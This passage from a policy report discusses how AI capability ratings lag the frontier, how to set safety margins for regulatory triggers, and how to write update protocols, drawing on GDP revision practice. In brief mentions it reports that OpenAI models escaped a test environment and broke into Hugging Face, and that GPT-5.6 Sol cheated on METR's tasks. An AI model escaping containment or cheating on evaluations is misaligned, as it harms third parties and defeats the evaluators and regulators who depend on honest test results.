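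| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3 (September 2025) | First external release of a frontier model, or a later version with meaningful new capabilities | None | For large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research |

Earlier versions of these policies contained numerical triggers. OpenAI's first framework called for new evaluations whenever effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) doubled. Anthropic once used a fourfold increase or six months of further training, and Google DeepMind aimed for a sixfold increase or three months. These numbers were somewhat arbitrary, but an outsider with the right data could have checked whether a company had missed a trigger. It is much harder to check whether a company should have recognised a "significant" change.

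A fixed interval is most useful for slow changes. If a developer improves a model a little every month, no single update may seem large enough to trigger a new assessment, although six together might be. Of the policies in the table, only Anthropic's limits how long this can go on. Even so, at the recent pace, the frontier can move 7.5 points between two of Anthropic's reports.

Internal use matters because a model can do harm before its release. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises New York Times reporting that enforcement was unclear in this case because the Act generally exempts testing before release. SB 53 addresses internal use more directly. It requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to send the state's Office of Emergency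 Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and reports to the office in writing.

Regulators can also ask for newer evidence. The AI Office gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first binding requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some of the questions were about independent evaluations and monitoring models after release. If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate a model itself, but its AI safety unit has only about 40 people, as Uuk notes, so it can't do this for every model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

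### Acting too late or too soon

Suppose a regulator requires special safeguards for models that score 160 or above on an index. A developer releases a model that would score 162, but the latest published rating covers only its predecessor, which scored 154. Until the new rating appears, the developer can offer the stronger model under the weaker model's rules. Labour policy can lag in the same way if a government relies on the OECD's exposure measure while the measure's AI ratings date from 2024.

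Publishing sooner doesn't help if the rating is wrong. If a rushed test rates a model at 162 when it belongs at 156, the developer has to limit a useful product for no good reason. If the test makes the opposite error, customers and officials may believe the model has been shown to need no safeguards. That can be worse than having no rating, because readers can at least see from an old date on a table that the newest model is missing.

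METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how easily a hasty rating could put a model on either side of a legal threshold. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure and 71 hours when it excluded cheating. A rule that applied above 40 hours would have exempted the model under the first estimate and covered it under the second. METR could decline to choose between the estimates, but a regulator with a deadline would have had to pick one.

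The law offers some protection against needless restrictions. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that a provider above the compute threshold can contest the presumption of systemic risk by showing that the model's capabilities don't pose one. If the Commission has designated a model individually, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but it needs new reasons. A mistaken designation could therefore last at least six months.

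How cautious a regulator should be depends on the cost of each mistake. Let *p* be the probability that a model is above the level of concern, *H* the expected harm of leaving such a model without safeguards, and *C* the cost of restricting a model that is below it. Safeguards are worthwhile when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

or, rearranged, when *p* is greater than *C* / (*C* + *H*). If the harm would be nine times the cost, the regulator should act once the probability exceeds 10%. If the two are equal, it should wait until the probability exceeds 50%.

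Nobody can reliably estimate *H* for a catastrophe, but the formula still shows why one rule won't suit every decision. An office can replace a poorly chosen writing assistant next month, but a developer can't take back a dangerous model's weights (the files needed to run it) after publishing them. Weaker evidence of danger is therefore enough to justify caution in the second case.

### A safety margin for the lag

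A regulator that knows how late its ratings are can set the trigger for action below the level of concern. If *L* is the level of concern, *g* the growth of the frontier per year and *T* the lag in years, then

trigger = *L* − *g* × *T*

If the frontier rises 15 points a year and ratings lag by six months, the margin between the trigger and the level of concern is 7.5 points. For a level of concern of 160, the trigger is 152.5. A rating of 152.5 describes the frontier six months earlier, so when it appears, the best current model is probably at about 160.

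*T* should also include the time that the regulator needs to respond. Otherwise the warning arrives on time but the safeguards don't.

| Delay | Length | Margin | Trigger for a level of 160 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating lag only | 6 months | 7.5 points | 152.5 |
| Rating lag plus six months to bring a rule into force | 12 months | 15 points | 145 |
| Annual indicator with six months of processing, at its slowest | 18 months | 22.5 points | 137.5 |

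For a time horizon, the margin is a ratio because the horizon grows by doubling. If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of about 2.8 in six months, so a regulator worried about 40-hour tasks would set its trigger at about 14 hours. The lower trigger would also have been within the range of METR's January 2026 suite, which could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

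Epoch's index allows a rough check of the 7.5-point margin. Gemini 3 Pro, at 153.1, passed the trigger of 152.5 when Google released it in November 2025. If no earlier model had done so, a rating with a six-month lag would have given the warning in mid-May 2026. By June, two models were at about 161. The margin would have roughly covered the lag but left no time to prepare safeguards.

The regulator needs a separate margin for error in the rating itself. Suppose ratings have a standard error of four points and the regulator wants to act whenever there is at least a 10% chance that a model is above 160. If the errors follow a normal distribution, it has to act at 1.28 standard errors, or about five points, below 160. Adding the 7.5 points for lag lowers the trigger to about 147.5. Adding the two margins together is somewhat cautious, but leaving out the margin for error would treat every rating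 as exact.

### When the margin is too small and what a larger one costs

The formula uses an average growth rate, which can change. If the whole frontier sped up by a factor of 1.9, as METR estimated for Anthropic's models, it would gain about 14 points in six months, and a 7.5-point margin would cover little more than half of that gain. The regulator would also notice the speedup late, because it calculates growth from old ratings.

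The margin between the trigger and the level of concern can fail to give warning if capability jumps suddenly, even when average growth is unchanged. Suppose the best model is rated 151, no developer releases a better one for nine months, and the next is rated 162. Growth over the whole period is about as fast as usual, but no model was rated within the margin, so the regulator received no warning.

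Progress can also be uneven across skills. A model might stay at 150 on a general index while becoming much better at breaking into computer systems. No margin on the general index will reliably catch that, so the regulator needs a rating for the dangerous skill, with a margin based on how fast that skill is improving. The Code of Practice requires signatories to leave a safety margin for later gains in capability, and also for weak elicitation and doubtful safeguards. It gives no formula, so signatories can set different margins for different skills, but they can also set margins that are too small.

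A larger margin covers bigger surprises but restricts more harmless models. The top model keeps its lead for a median of about seven weeks, so three or four new leaders would fall within a 7.5-point margin over six months. The rule would restrict them and the similar models that slower developers released later, although none had reached the level of concern. The 22.5-point margin for a slow annual indicator would restrict far more harmless models. Its trigger of 137.5 is below the 142.7 that Epoch gives o1, a model from 2024, so safeguards meant for models at 160 would have started about a year and a half early.

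The burden is much lighter if crossing the trigger requires only a new test. A regulator could demand a current evaluation at 152.5 and impose safeguards if the result is close to 160. If the evaluation takes three weeks, the second step needs a margin for lag of less than one point. The regulator would still need the separate margin for measurement error, and an evaluator with enough access and staff to finish on time.

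## What should an update protocol specify?

An update protocol is a set of written rules for keeping an indicator current. It should specify which models the maintainers rate, what triggers an update, when they stop accepting new evidence for it, how they add and remove benchmarks, who reviews the results, when a provisional rating becomes final, and how they correct errors. The maintainers need to publish these rules before they see the scores, or they could pick whichever rules give the ratings they prefer. For most indicators, it is reasonable to refresh ratings every three months, issue provisional ratings in between for models that may take the lead, and revise the scale once a year.

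### An annual report that could not keep up

The International AI Safety Report followed the schedule of international AI summits. An interim version appeared in Seoul in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 ahead of a summit in Paris, and the second on 3 February 2026, shortly before one in India. Ministers therefore had fresh evidence when they met, which is a good reason for fixed dates, but AI developers did not schedule their releases around the summits.

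The writing period for the first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* ended on 5 December 2024. Before the report was published, OpenAI announced early test results for o3. In a note at the front, the report's chair, Bengio (2025), told readers that o3 had done much better than any earlier model on some of the hardest tests. He added that there was no public information about its real-world capabilities, and that readers should bear in mind that AI had improved since the experts wrote their risk assessments. This is a good way to handle a release just after a cut-off date, because the note was short, separate from the reviewed text, and clear about what was not yet known.

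A note could not cover the rest of 2025, so on 15 October the team published its First Key Update, a shorter report on capabilities and risks. In the foreword, Bengio explained that AI was moving "too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace", and that significant changes could happen within months, and sometimes weeks (*International AI Safety Report 2025*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). The Second Key Update followed on 25 November (*Second key update*, Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025). It covered safeguards and risk management, so only the October update brought new evidence on capabilities.

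Without that update, policymakers would have been using evidence that was 14 months old by the time the second edition appeared. The update reduced the maximum age of the evidence to about ten months. If the team had published it halfway between the two editions, with about two months of processing, the maximum would have been about eight months. Instead, the team published nothing for almost nine months and then released three publications in less than four months.

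The Safety Report's evidence grew old mainly because a year passed between editions. Review added less delay. The second edition covered evidence published before December 2025 and came out about two months later, even though more than 100 experts contributed. By comparison, the OECD took seven months to publish its beta ratings.

Even a shorter report can be out of date by the time it is published. The October update reported that the best systems solved over 60% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. The best score had passed 70% since the team finalised the text, according to the announcement, *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2025).

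The team also changed how it described progress. In October it reported that the 50% time horizon of the leading systems had risen from 18 minutes to over two hours in a year. In February, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that AI agents could "reliably" complete some tasks that take a programmer about half an hour. The February figure is probably lower because it assumes a higher success rate, not because ability declined. But a policymaker who read only the summaries could easily have concluded that AI had got worse. A protocol should therefore fix the headline measure as well as the dates.

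No Key Update to the second edition seems to have appeared by autumn 2026, although AI kept advancing. If the team had announced a date for one, readers would know whether it was late.

### Calendar, event and continuous updating

| Method | What starts an update | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | A date | Readers and reviewers can plan | A model released just after the cut-off has to wait |
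| Event | A major release, a saturated benchmark or a serious error | Important changes appear quickly | Somebody has to decide what is important |
| Continuous | Any new result | The wait is shortest | A rating can change after people have quoted it |

Updating in response to events, such as a new model taking the lead, seems well suited to a field that moves in jumps. The lead on Epoch AI's index changes roughly seven times a year. At METR's minimum of one to two weeks per evaluation, evaluating each new leading model would take seven to 15 weeks of work a year, which is feasible for an organisation with enough staff.

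During the six-month gap in METR's chart in 2026, a reader in August could not tell whether no important model had come out or METR could not rate the ones that had. A publication calendar requires maintainers to publish something on each scheduled date, even if it is only a list of unrated models and the reasons they are unrated.

The maintainers also need a definition of a major release that doesn't depend on the developer's publicity. They could count a model as major if it outscores the current leader on benchmarks they chose in advance. This rule would miss a model that works in a new way but does not yet lead, as an early reasoning model might, so someone should also be able to call for an update on their own judgement, as long as they publish the reason.

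Continuous updating suits an index that a computer can recalculate in minutes. It works badly for expert scales, because a panel can't meet every time a new score arrives. Continuous updating also requires an archive of past values, so that if a company quotes a rating on Monday and the maintainers refit the index on Tuesday, the company's readers can still find Monday's value.

Combining scheduled and event-driven updates avoids most of these weaknesses. Readers get an update every quarter, an event rule triggers an earlier one when a new model is too important to leave until then, and the scale changes only in an annual revision, separate from routine updates.

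### What official statisticians write down in advance

Statistical agencies have long had to publish figures before all the evidence is in. The best-known example is gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces. Walton and Dey-Chowdhury (2026) explain in *Managing the trade-off between timeliness and accuracy in producing our best estimates* that Britain's first estimate for a quarter comes out six weeks after the quarter ends, but the full annual calculation uses more than 349 data sources. Early figures therefore have to change as more of the data arrives.

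The Office for National Statistics (ONS) has a written policy for these changes. It covers every quarterly and annual series in the national accounts and lists the publications that contain them. The ONS has extended the policy to the releases scheduled for 2027, and the January 2026 version is still available on the National Archives website. Users can therefore find out when a figure may change before the ONS publishes it. They can also compare the two versions of the policy, so they could see if the agency changed its rules after an awkward result.

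The ONS publishes its first estimate about 40 days after the quarter and fuller accounts at about 85 days, then reconciles the figures in more detail in its annual accounts, the Blue Book. MNI, a financial news service, reported that the old preliminary estimate came out after 25 days with about 45% of the data, followed by a second estimate at 55 days with 65% and a final one at 85 days with 90%. The ONS dropped the 25-day estimate to get a better first figure. Makers of AI indicators also have to choose between publishing early and waiting for more data. They could require results on at least half of an indicator's benchmarks before publishing a provisional rating.

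The agency also limits how far back a revision can go. In most years, the Blue Book can change the quarterly figures back to 1997. In 2024, the ONS did not fully open the earlier years to revision, and its measure of that year's revisions starts in 2020. The ONS reports that in 2025, new data and methods for estimating research and development changed figures across the whole period. An AI indicator could follow a similar rule. A refresh would add new models without changing old ratings, and the annual revision could reopen everything.

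The ONS measures its revisions by comparing one vintage of the figures with the next. It averages the size of the change in each quarter's estimate, ignoring direction, to get the mean absolute revision. The IMF treats such analysis as part of a sound policy, along with a schedule for compiling and releasing the figures, an advance calendar of releases and a plan for explaining changes to users.

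An outside regulator also checks the ONS's work. In *Revisions of estimates of UK Gross Domestic Product (GDP)*, the Office for Statistics Regulation required the ONS, among other things, to keep improving its early estimates, particularly at turning points in the economy. For AI, the equivalent of a turning point is the arrival of a new kind of model, such as the reasoning models that the OECD's experts saw only in an early version. AI indicators have no such regulator, but their maintainers could invite an outside panel to examine their revisions every year.

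### Where the comparison with GDP fails

The maintainers of an AI indicator have to collect and store much more when they first test a model than GDP statisticians do when they first estimate a quarter, including the model's answers and the harness they used. GDP statisticians keep receiving evidence after the quarter ends, as companies file accounts and slower surveys come in. Getting more evidence about a model requires somebody to run more tests, and the developer may withdraw the model before that happens.

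The GDP timetable is also too slow for AI indicators. An 85-day wait is tolerable for GDP because the quarter remains important for years. The median leader on Epoch AI's index keeps the top spot for about seven weeks, so a final rating published after 85 days would arrive about five weeks after the model had lost the lead.

GDP also has no maximum, so it can't saturate as a benchmark can. A developer can train a model on benchmark questions and advertise the score, while few companies gain from inflating national GDP figures. A policy copied from the ONS would therefore lack rules for retiring saturated tests and handling leaked ones.

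### Choosing models and benchmarks

Rating only the models that are convenient to test is an easy way to bias an indicator. A protocol can prevent this with a rule such as "the most capable public model from each of ten named developers, plus any other model that may take the lead". Each edition should also list the models that qualified but have no rating, with the reason. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether a rating is missing because the developer refused access or because there weren't enough staff to test the model.

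Maintainers should add a new benchmark only after testing it on models already on the scale. They could require results from at least eight models by three or more developers, with scores between 10% and 90%, for the same reasons that apply to anchors and linking error. They could then publish the results for two editions without counting them in the rating, to give outsiders time to find faulty questions.

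How quickly a benchmark should be retired depends on the reason. Maintainers should suspend a leaked benchmark as soon as they have good evidence of the leak, because it can raise some models' ratings immediately. A saturated benchmark does less harm, because it mostly adds nearly the same number of points to every leading model, so it can stay until the next annual revision. A workable threshold for saturation is a score of 95% or more by two models from different developers, since the benchmark then barely separates the best models.

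However, 95% is too late to begin building a replacement. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 went from 38% to 98% in six months. If a replacement takes six months to build, its makers would have had to start when the best model still failed most of the problems. The protocol therefore needs a warning level, perhaps 40%, at which work on a harder test begins.

### Reviewing, finalising and correcting ratings

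Subject experts read early drafts of the International AI Safety Report. The full draft then goes to a panel nominated by governments and international organisations, a group of senior researchers, and representatives of industry and civil society. The reviewers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose systems the authors assess. The authors decide which comments to accept, so the companies can point out mistakes but cannot block a finding.

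A quarterly refresh needs a lighter review. Two outside reviewers could check the calculations and a sample of the model's answers, while the developer has five working days to report factual errors. A scale based on expert judgment might need a larger group, such as the network of AI researchers and psychologists that the OECD plans to use. If the reviewers miss the deadline, the maintainers can still publish the rating as provisional.

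A provisional rating should become final when the maintainers have run every required benchmark and checked the results for cheating. It also needs an expiry date, such as the release of the next quarterly edition. Without one, a rough estimate can stay in the table for a year, and readers can come to treat it as established. If the evidence is still too weak when the rating expires, the maintainers should withdraw the number and explain why. METR was right not to choose among its three values for GPT-5.6 Sol, and a protocol should allow "no reliable rating" as a result.

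Calling a rating "final" can only mean that the planned tests are complete. Someone may still find an error in them, so the protocol should specify how large an error must be to justify an immediate correction. If the threshold is one point, smaller errors wait for the next edition, and larger ones require immediate corrections to the ratings of every affected model, old or new. The uncorrected values stay in the archive, with a link to the correction.

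Each vintage in that archive should contain the ratings, the scores behind them, the code and the version of the scale. It should also have a permanent address, so that anyone who quotes a rating can cite the exact vintage.

### One year under such a protocol

Suppose an institute rates models by averaging their scores on four benchmarks, in reading, mathematics, programming and planning. It publishes on the first day of March, June, September and December, with a cut-off one month before each date, and revises the scale in December. Its evidence is between one and four months old, or two and a half months on average. The frontier on Epoch AI's index has recently risen by about 15 points a year, so evidence of that average age is about three points behind it. The annual indicator with six months of processing is about 15 points behind.

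The table shows every rating the institute publishes during the year. The model names are invented.

| Model | 1 March | 1 June | 24 July | 1 September | 1 December, version 1.1 | 1 December, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 60 | 60 | 61 | 61 | 61 | 44 |
| Birch | 64 | 64 | 65 | 65 | 65 | 49 |
| Cedar | 74 (provisional) | 71 | 73 | 73 | 73 | 59 |
| Dogwood | | 74 | 76 | 76 | 76 | 63 |
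| Elm | | | | 80 | 80 | 69 |
| Fir | | | | | 84 | 75 |

**March.** Cedar comes out on 3 February, two days after the cut-off. If the institute followed only its calendar, Cedar would wait 118 days for a rating. But its developer claims that it beats Birch, so the institute runs two of the four benchmarks, mathematics and programming. Cedar scores ten points higher than Birch on both. The institute adds ten points to Birch's 64 and publishes a provisional rating of 74, plus or minus five points. The bottom of that range, 69, is still above Birch's 64, so readers can conclude that Cedar is better than Birch, but not by how much.

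By June, the institute has run the other two benchmarks, and Cedar beats Birch by only four points on each. Cedar's average lead is seven points, and its final rating is 71. Dogwood, released in April, gets 74, three points more than Cedar, but a reader who remembered Cedar's 74 from March might think the two models were equal.

Cedar and Dogwood, which come from different developers, score 96% and 97% on the reading benchmark, which triggers the benchmark's retirement in December. The institute began work on a harder reading test the year before, when scores passed the warning level, so it can start the overlap run immediately. It tests Alder first because Alder's developer has announced that it will withdraw the model in August.

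On 8 July an outside researcher reports that ten of the 100 programming tasks reject correct solutions. The institute posts a warning the next day. Because it has stored all the models' answers, it can correct the scores without rerunning any model. After the correction, Alder and Birch are each credited with four of the ten tasks, and Cedar and Dogwood with eight each. Programming counts for a quarter of the rating, so Alder and Birch gain one point each, and Cedar and Dogwood gain two. The institute publishes the corrected ratings on 24 July as version 1.1.

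In September, Elm enters at 80. The September table scores both Elm and Dogwood on the same version and shows a difference of four points. Comparing Elm's score with Dogwood's 74 in the June edition would suggest six points of progress, but two of those come from the correction. The institute also publishes the full design of version 2, which replaces the old reading test with the harder one. Fir doesn't come out until October, so nobody could have designed the new version to suit it.

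In December, the institute publishes both versions side by side. Elm's score falls from 80 to 69 on the new version because it scored 97% on the old reading test and 53% on the new one. A newspaper that compared Elm's 80 in September with Fir's 75 in December would report that AI had become worse, even though Fir scores higher than Elm on both versions.

Both versions put the models in the same order, but ratings rise more from Alder to Fir on version 2 (31 points) than on version 1.1 (23 points). Some of the improvement didn't show on the old reading test, where the two models were only eight points apart, compared with 40 on the new test. All six models have ratings on version 2, including the one that is no longer available, so readers can use that version to see the trend for the whole year.

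### Are fixed rules too rigid?

Rules written for last year's models can be a poor fit for this year's. A rule that requires a final rating within three months would work well for a test with fixed answers, but it would be harmful if a model cheated on most of the long tasks and the evaluator had to rebuild them. The Safety Report's history supports this objection, because the team had to depart from its annual cycle to keep the report useful.

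But that departure worked because the team announced and explained it. A protocol can allow exceptions on the same terms. The maintainers explain the problem and what they will do differently, and publish this before they know how the ratings will change, wherever possible. They also publish the result under the old rule for one more edition, if it still gives one. If they need an exception every quarter, the rule is wrong and should change at the next annual revision.

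The protocol can set strict rules for dates, archives and version numbers, because maintainers can save a dated copy whatever kind of model is released. Saturation levels and the choice of benchmarks depend on how AI develops, so maintainers should review them every year.

### Can maintainers use revisions to get the result they want?

Choosing how to revise the scale after seeing the results can bias the ranking, even if no one is dishonest. Suppose two models are equally good, and the maintainers consider five defensible revisions. If each has an even chance of putting a given model first, and the five results are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97%. In practice, the revisions would share most of their data, so the chance would be lower, but a sponsor or developer could probably still find one that puts their preferred model first.

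A quarterly refresh gives little opportunity for this because the scale stays the same. Maintainers face the choice in the annual revision. If they publish the new design before they have the scores, as the institute did in September, they can't choose it for its effect on a later model. They could still favour a model already on the scale, so the December edition needs both versions.

As another check, the maintainers can use the record of revisions to calculate the mean revision, which, unlike the mean absolute revision, accounts for the direction of each change. In the July correction, the changes were +1, +1, +2 and +2, so both measures equal 1.5. All were upward, as expected when a test has been rejecting correct answers. If one developer's provisional ratings fell year after year while its rivals' did not, outsiders would have reason to suspect that the early ratings relied too heavily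 on that developer's claims.

### Can a small team afford the reruns?

In the invented year, the institute rated six models on four benchmarks, which took 24 runs, counting each model on each benchmark as one run. The scale revision needed six more, one for each model on the new reading test, and the July correction needed none. Keeping the series comparable therefore increased the number of runs by a quarter, while rerunning everything in December would have doubled it.

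Even six runs of an expensive test may be too many. FrontierMath Erdős can cost up to $300 for each of its 68 problems, or as much as $20,400 for one model and $122,400 for six. Tests of agents also take staff time, since people have to check for cheating. A small team that uses such tests will have to limit its reruns to a few models spread across the scale and mark the converted ratings of the others as estimates. It may also have to revise its scale every two years instead of every year.

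The institute could save more by rating fewer models or dropping the provisional ratings, which duplicate some of the work. It should still pay to store the models' answers. Without them, the July correction would have required four new runs, and nobody could have rerun Alder after August.
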